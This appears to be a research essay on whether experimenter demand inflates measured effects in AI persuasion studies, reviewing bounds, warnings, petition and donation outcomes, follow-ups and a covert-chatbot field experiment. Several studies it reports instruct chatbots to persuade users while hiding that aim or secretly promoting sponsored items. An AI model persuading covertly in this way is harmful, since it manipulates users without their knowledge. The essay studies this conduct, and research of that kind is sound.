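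Participants may also have guessed the hypothesis without help. When asked to pick it from six or seven options, 33% of those who had received no information chose correctly. Random guessing would give 14% to 17%, so perhaps only a fifth knew the answer. To see whether good guessers inflate effects, Mummolo and Peterson compared the effects in participants' second experiment between those who had guessed the purpose of their first and those who had not. The effect was 6 points larger among the good guessers, with a standard error of 4 points. Good guessers made up about 38% of this sample, so if demand caused the whole difference, it would inflate the overall effect by 2 to 3 points.

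Later experiments had similar results. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This changed what participants believed about the study's purpose but not their answers, even in an experiment that tried to change attitudes toward a social group. The participants came from Prolific, as they do in many AI persuasion studies. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) went further and pushed the two groups in an experiment in opposite directions, as a dishonest researcher might. They found no evidence that this eliminated or reversed real effects in the laboratory, on Prolific or on Mechanical Turk.

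The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays Gaurav Sood's objection to Mummolo and Peterson's results, which is that participants ignored the information about the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson's own figures give this some support. In their experiment on choosing news stories, explicitly stating the hypothesis raised the share of participants who could identify it by only 19 percentage points. If each newly informed person had inflated the effect by 10 points, the average effect would have risen by just 1.9 points, which is easy to miss. Inattention probably offers less protection from demand effects when participants have to read and answer messages for ten minutes than it does in an ordinary survey experiment.

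### Asking participants to shift their answers

Researchers can also bound demand effects by creating more demand on purpose. De Quidt and colleagues did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, who played economic games or did a simple task for money. In the weak version, the researchers said they expected participants to do more, or less, than they normally would. In the strong version, they used the phrase "You will do us a favor if you" to ask participants to do more, or less.

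The gap between people asked for more and people asked for less averaged 0.13 SD when the request was weak. When the request was strong, the gap averaged about 0.6 SD and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 SD across tasks. In a separate experiment where people made the same decision before and after a strong request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move, and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

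These responses give bounds if people don't, on average, defy the request, and if any demand the study already creates is weaker than the request. The true average answer in each group then lies between the average of those asked for less and the average of those asked for more. A hypothetical study of AI persuasion shows how to turn these ranges into bounds on a treatment effect. The numbers are average agreement after the chat.

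| | Asked for lower agreement | No request | Asked for higher agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 59 | 62 | 63 |
| Control chat | 51 | 52 | 53 |

The ordinary estimate is 62 − 52 = 10 points. The lowest possible effect is the lowest treated average minus the highest control average, 59 − 53 = 6 points. The highest possible effect is the highest treated average minus the lowest control average, 63 − 51 = 12 points. Because even the lowest possible effect is above zero, demand could change the size of the effect but could not account for all of it.

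The same numbers also give a corrected estimate under stronger assumptions. If the requests leave no doubt about what the researchers want, and if they move answers equally far up and down, the true average is halfway between the average answers under the two requests. This midpoint is 61 in the treated group and 52 in the control group, so the true effect is 9 points and demand added 1 point. Treated participants who received no request averaged 62, closer to the upper figure, because many of them had already guessed that the researchers wanted agreement.

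The bounds can be narrow or very wide. In one task, people alternated between pressing two keys for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for one cent per 100 points scored. The weak requests bounded the effect of pay between 0.67 and 0.75 SD. The strong requests bounded it between 0.23 and 1.21 SD, which still excludes zero. To choose between these ranges, researchers have to judge how strong the demand in their own study is likely to be. De Quidt and colleagues think the weak requests are already stronger than the hints in a typical study.

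De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the research since then in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited. They argue that good design is normally enough and that bounds work well where doubts remain.

### Why a persuasive chat may be different

AI persuasion studies lack several of the obstacles that usually prevent demand effects. The chatbot argues for one side for several minutes before participants answer the same question again, so they can easily work out which answer would count as success. They also know that they can give that answer by moving the slider further toward the chatbot's side than last time. Returning participants in the 2025 studies may also have remembered the purpose from an earlier debriefing.

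Participants may also have more reason to give the answer they think is wanted. Changing an answer about immigration costs them nothing, unlike giving away money in a game. Most online surveys have no researcher present whom participants might want to please, but they may want to please a chatbot that has just spent ten minutes politely answering their points.

Mummolo and Peterson's worst-case figure of 2 to 3 points assumes that about 38% of participants guess the study's purpose. If everyone guesses it, the same calculation gives 6 points, which would reduce the 9.4-point average effect in the 2025 studies to 3.4. This scenario is pessimistic rather than likely, because the 6 points come from an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

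The strong requests from the economic games suggest a different limit. Their gap of 0.6 SD equals 15 points when the SD is 25 points. Half of that gap, 7.5 points, is roughly how far an open request for a favor would raise an answer, while half of the weak gap is only 1.6 points. A chat would have to create more demand than an open request to explain all 9.4 points. This isn't impossible, because the most responsive game would give a figure of about 13 points, and opinions may be easier to adjust than decisions about money.

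Demand may also be weaker than the design suggests. Participants who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them may not know that the researchers hope it succeeds, and some may think the study tests whether they can resist manipulation. The chatbot's aim may also be less obvious than it looks. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, awareness of a persuasion attempt was 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale when participants read about the chatbot's aim beforehand, so some of the others had not fully recognized it.

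### Disclosures and warnings

A search found no AI persuasion experiment that randomly assigned participants to be told which answer the researchers hoped for, though one may exist. The closest experiments vary what participants know about the chatbot.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026, all participants talked with the same persuasive chatbot. One group saw no label, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the label alone, and only 6.3 points with the label and instructions. The label alone probably had no effect because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking with an AI system.

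*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, from February 2026, tested a warning about political bias on 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT argued with each participant against an economic misconception they held. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning and by 0.86 with it, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% CI: 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it.

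In September 2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reported a larger reduction in attitude change from a more general warning. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% CI: 37% to 60%).

It is tempting to read these reductions as the part of the effect that was never real. But a warning can change how much people are persuaded as well as what they report:

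change in reported effect = change in real persuasion + change in demand.

Very different combinations of persuasion and demand fit the same result. The next table uses the fall from 12.6 to 6.3 points and, for simplicity, assumes the whole shift is persuasion plus demand. Each arrow runs from the value without the disclosure to the value with it.

| Possible explanation | Real persuasion | Demand |
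|---|---|---|
| People trusted the chatbot less | 12.6 → 6.3 | 0 → 0 |
| People thought the researchers wanted them to resist | 9.6 → 9.6 | 3 → −3.3 |
| People trusted it much less, but some now tried to help the researchers | 12.6 → 3.3 | 0 → 3 |

Good evidence suggests that warnings affect more than the final answer. People who read the chatbot's instructions rated it as colder and more manipulative, and said they had argued against it more in their heads. Participants who received the strong warning about political bias wrote longer, more argumentative messages and afterwards reported less trust in AI chatbots. Participants could fake this resistance to please the researchers, but arguing takes more effort than moving a slider to report an attitude.

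*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) shows that beliefs about the source can change persuasion even without a warning. All participants talked with ChatGPT-4o, but some believed their partner was a human expert, and others believed it was a layperson or ChatGPT. Participants changed their beliefs more with the expert label. A warning that makes a chatbot seem less reliable could plausibly reduce persuasion.

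The literacy warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general (−0.8 points on a 0–100 scale, confidence interval −2.4 to 0.7). This result does not show that the lost persuasion was due to experimenter demand, because people can become suspicious of one chatbot without changing their general view of AI.

These experiments still provide some evidence against strong demand effects. If many participants wanted to help the chatbot succeed but didn't know its aim, telling them the aim should have increased the reported effect, but the effect halved. The second literacy experiment also told some participants which side the AI system would argue for. This made little further difference, with a reduction of 3.5 points for the specific warning and 3.2 for the general one. But both estimates are imprecise, and any participant could learn the chatbot's side by talking with it.

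### Separating demand from trust

To isolate demand, researchers would have to change what participants believe about the study without changing what they believe about the chatbot. Other precautions cannot isolate it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, began with distractor questions and later asked participants to describe in their own words what had influenced them. These steps may make compliance less likely or easier to notice, but they don't measure how much remains.

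The requests that de Quidt and colleagues used would work if participants read them after the conversation, just before the second rating. Half of each group would read that the researchers expect people to agree more with the policy after such a chat, and half that they expect people to agree less. The conversation is over by then, so the request can't change how much people trust the chatbot during it. The request could still make them reconsider the arguments, but most of the difference between the two halves' ratings should come from the wish to please the researchers.

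Such a test is feasible. Detecting a gap of 0.13 SD (3.25 points) with 80% probability would take about 330 people per group, assuming an SD of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers. Using two requests in both the treatment and control conditions would create four groups, or about 1,300 people in total.

A cheaper version would ask everyone for a normal second rating and then repeat the question with a request. In the economic games, this produced gaps similar to those between separate groups. In an AI study, participants would be answering the same question for the third time, and their wish to stay consistent could make the gap, and therefore the bounds, too narrow.

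## Behavior, delayed answers and disguised outcomes as checks

Moving a slider takes little effort, and participants usually do it a few minutes after the chat, in a survey whose purpose they can guess. Researchers can instead measure behavior that requires time or money, ask again weeks later, or ask in a survey that seems unrelated to the chatbot. These measures should be less open to demand and consistency pressure, though none avoids both.

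### Signing a petition

Most AI persuasion studies record only what people report. In their election experiments, for example, Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote but did not measure voting, a limitation noted in a comment published by Science Media Centre España.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured actions among UK adults, with 8,000 participants in Study 1 and 9,950 in Study 2. Each participant received one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it, talked with a model for about 7 minutes, and rated both again. The model was instructed to get them to sign and to hide that aim. The control group, about a fifth of participants,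 instead discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

Everyone then had a chance to sign, which required entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organization. The team counted only people who completed every step. The table shows the effects compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
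| Chose the petition's organization over another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Donated from their own bonus | +£0.08 | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money | +2.3 | not measured |

The percentage points here are shares of people, not points on a scale. The clicking result is the weakest of the four because it was no longer significant when the team left out the child poverty petition.

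A signature avoids several problems of rating scales. It has no midpoint or ceiling in the usual sense, it can't result from a tendency to agree with written statements, and few people would enter their email address by accident. Signing also brings unwanted emails.

But it doesn't rule out demand effects. The chatbot had just asked participants to sign, so they knew which action would count as success. In the economic games of de Quidt and colleagues, participants changed decisions about real money when the researchers asked for a favor. Some people may have signed because they were in a paid study and wanted to be helpful.

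Consistency pressure can also affect signatures, probably by making the effect larger. A participant who has twice rated her support as high may feel that she has to sign. Control participants also rated the petition twice, but no chatbot had built on their answers. In Study 2, one set of instructions used this pressure deliberately. The model led people from shared values through small commitments to an explicit pledge, and signing rose by 20.6 pp, close to the average for all strategies. A street canvasser can use the same technique, so this part of the effect is persuasion, not measurement error. The part that comes from filling in two rating scales would not occur on the street.

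### When ratings and actions disagree

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chats with the largest effects on petition support also had the largest effects on signing. We would expect that pattern if ratings and signatures both measured how persuasive a chat was. The two effects correlated at 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in Study 1, and at 0.18 across the eight strategies in Study 2.

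These correlations are based on few data points. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Random error in the estimates also pulls correlations toward zero. This was probably a minor problem in Study 2. The published test for differences in signing between strategies (χ² = 22.4 with 7 degrees of freedom) implies that roughly two thirds of the variance between the strategies' estimated effects reflected real differences.

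In Study 1, instructions to give facts about the issue raised petition support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD under other instructions, but the effects on signing were similar, at 12 and 13 pp. In Study 2, the same instructions were among the best for changing ratings but increased signing the least, by 16.2 pp. Letting the model combine all the other strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 pp.

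One explanation is that persuading and mobilizing are different tasks. The effects on ratings came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing came mostly from people who did. A supporter may need only a reminder and a link, while an opponent can become less opposed and still be far from signing. The team's check indicated that ceiling effects on the rating scale did not cause this split.

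Another possible explanation is that ratings partly measure how good people thought the arguments were. Participants' reports of how much they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effects on petition support in Study 1, and at −0.15 with the effects on signing. Chats full of facts could raise both reported learning and reported support if people use the support question to credit the arguments, which is the response substitution described earlier. The correlation with learning is equally consistent with information really persuading people, so we cannot tell from these data which explanation is right. The data do show that ranking models or prompts by their effect on ratings is a poor guide to their effect on signatures.

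Reported belief and behavior disagreed in a similar way in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories. Participants reported more belief after arguments for a theory and less after arguments against it, but only the arguments against it had a large effect on the mock social media posts they wrote. Some of the reported rise in belief may not have been real. Participants may also have believed the theory more but not wanted to spread it.

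### Donating part of a bonus

In the last of their 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with a model that discussed a non-political topic. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

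Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, described the AI as nearly three times as effective, and the current version says more than three times. The multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' effect has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is right, the ratio could be between 2.3 and about 11.

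The lead itself is much more precise (11.3 to 18.1 pence), and demand is less likely to explain it, because both the AI and the canvassers asked for a donation. Demand could more easily explain the difference from the control group, since nobody had asked those participants for money. The stakes were also tiny, and someone might give up 20 pence to be agreeable but not £20.

### How much of the effect lasts

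A participant who moved the slider to please a chatbot has little reason to do so again a month later, so if the effect is still there, some of it was probably real attitude change.

In 2025 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after one month and found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If the immediate effect was 8.4 percentage points, 3.0 to 3.5 points remained. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that Lin and colleagues also followed up with participants weeks after the chat and found that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained.

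Much less of the effect remains over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from their three policy studies to rate the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their chat, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The team had not preregistered this follow-up.

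The team argues that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants saying what researchers want to hear. This is reasonable for the 1.9 percentage points that lasted, but it does not show that the other 11 were real.

### Why fading is ambiguous

Suppose a measured effect of 8.4 points falls to 3.4 a month later. If all 8.4 points were real persuasion, about 60% of it faded as people forgot the arguments or heard others. If 5 points were a demand effect that had vanished by the second survey, the 3.4 points of real persuasion didn't fade. The same two measurements could also come from 6.4 points of real persuasion that fell by nearly half, plus a 2-point demand effect that vanished.

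With P for real persuasion, D for demand and s and d for the shares of each that remain,

immediate effect = P + D
later effect = sP + dD.

Two measurements cannot determine four unknowns. If demand has disappeared (d = 0) and real persuasion has not grown, the later effect is a lower limit for P. Under those assumptions, at least 3.4 of the 8.4 points in the example were real persuasion.

Demand may not disappear completely, because people can remember their answers. A man who moved his slider to 70 to be polite may recall a month later that he is "about 70" on this policy. The later effect then contains a copy of the earlier report. If the remembered answer has weight w in the new one,

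later effect = (1 − w) × (persuasion that remains) + w × (effect reported right after the chat).

For memory of the answer to explain all of the lasting effect in the 2025 studies, w would have to be 0.36 to 0.42 after a month, which seems too high. In the recession experiment of Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, the anchor's weight was about 0.07 after nine days. At that weight, a remembered answer would contribute 0.6 of the 3.4 points. People's own answers may keep more weight than a number supplied by researchers, but they would need about five times as much, and after a month instead of nine days.

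People can also come to believe an opinion they first stated out of politeness, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts. The lasting change would then be real, even though a demand effect started it.

The baseline question can also inflate the persistence percentages. If it shrinks the immediate effect from 10 points to 8, but people have forgotten their baseline answer a month later, a remaining effect of 3.2 points is measured in full. The published share would then be 40% when the true share was 32%. Whether this attenuation fades over a month is unknown, because the experiments by Jordan and colleagues took only minutes.

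The direction of a lasting effect can sometimes be more informative than its size. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* compared conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views with a non-political conversation. Attempts to weaken views lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that attempts to strengthen them raised it. If participants had simply reported what the AI was aiming for, their confidence should also have risen when it tried to strengthen their views. A ceiling effect could explain part of the difference, since people who are already confident have little room to report more.

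Comparisons between persuaders are easier to interpret after a delay, provided that experimenter demand was about equal initially. In an experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, and others discussed the policy with a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, they rated the policy immediately and again five weeks later. The effects of the video and the chatbot did not differ detectably at either time.

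Delayed measurement can require a much larger sample. Detecting an effect 40% as large takes about six times as many people, or 11 times as many if the correlation with the baseline answer also falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Many participants also don't return. The September 2026 follow-up reached 69% of the people in the policy studies, and those who don't return may have responded to the chat differently from those who do.

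### Hiding the link to the experiment

Participants who receive a second invitation from the same researchers can guess what it is about. Walter (2025) tried to prevent such guessing in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the United States should support Ukraine, and then chatted with GPT-4o for up to 6 minutes. In the treated group, the model tried to move them toward the middle of the scale. Polarization on the issue fell by about 20 percentage points compared with the control group.

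About 29 days later, Walter invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey. It came from a different researcher account on Prolific, had a new layout and color scheme, and placed the question about Ukraine among filler questions. About 70% of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant.

This is better evidence against demand effects than an ordinary follow-up. People who don't connect the survey with the chatbot have no reason to please its makers or to match what they said in December. But the question was the same as before, so some may still have recognized it, and a remembered answer can influence people even when they have forgotten where they gave it.

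The control group's chatbot also discussed Ukraine, with instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their view. If that pushed some of them further from the middle, the difference between the groups overstates how much the persuasive chatbot moderated opinion, even with a disguised follow-up.

Walter's follow-up was also both later and disguised, so a smaller effect in it could come from forgetting or from the loss of demand. Researchers could separate the two by randomizing the disguise. On the same day, half of each group would answer an openly related survey and the other half a disguised one. The bias from knowing the source would then be

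(treated − control in the open survey) − (treated − control in the disguised survey).

If the SD is 25 points and the correlation is 0.8, researchers need about 1,760 people in each of the four groups, or about 7,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 2 points. At Walter's return rate, they would have to start with about 10,000.

Researchers can also disguise the behavior they are measuring. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them without telling participants. Because participants didn't know which books were sponsored, they couldn't pick one to help the researchers, and they had no recorded opinion to stay consistent with. This removes both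 problems more completely than a petition does. But the result concerns purchases, and most people care less about which novel they get than about immigration, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about political opinions.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The largest gap between open and hidden persuasion attempts comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, published in November 2026. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without disclosing that it was doing so. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

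The researchers needed to know each person's opinion before the eight weeks began because the chatbot would argue against it. They measured the outcome with an attitude scale, reported in standard deviations (SD), and a yes-or-no question about the policy. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation.

If the groups were equal in size, the covert estimate has a margin of error between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, depending on how well the first answers predicted the last. The covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but it is clearly smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

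It is tempting to treat the covert result as the honest effect and the remaining 0.33 SD as demand. That would be a mistake, because the two groups also differed in how much persuasion they received. Everyone in the open condition was assigned a conversation about the policy. In the covert condition, people heard arguments only if the policy came up while they were using the chatbot for their own purposes. The estimate averages over everyone, including people who never mentioned it. If the covert chatbot could influence only those who did, the effect on them is 0.034 SD divided by their share of the group:

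| Share who brought up the policy | Effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

If one person in ten raised the topic, the covert arguments would have been about as persuasive as the open ones for the people who heard them. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction by treating persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment ensures that participants receive the message and measures whether they accept it.

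Attention also differed. A person who asks for help with a household budget may skim a remark about taxes, while someone in a conversation about taxes has to reply to it. A covert chatbot also has to keep its arguments short and mild to go unnoticed, while an openly persuasive one can give ten reasons in a row.

Timing could also explain the difference. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, whereas the covert arguments could have come at any point during them. If both groups answered the final questions at the end, people had more time to forget the covert arguments. A drop to 40% of the original effect within a month, as in the 2025 studies, would reduce 0.36 SD to 0.14 SD even without any demand effect.

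People in the open condition had more reason to be on guard than people who did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them, which should have weakened the open conversation's effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot's effect halved when participants read its persuasive instructions beforehand. Demand could have raised answers in the open condition while suspicion lowered them, and the gap of 0.33 SD reflects the net effect of both.

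Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. This could be true even if the survey estimates are unbiased, since a correct estimate of a conversation's effect is a poor forecast of what happens when few people have one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although every political campaign has access to the technology. Low exposure could explain this even if every study participant reported their opinion truthfully.
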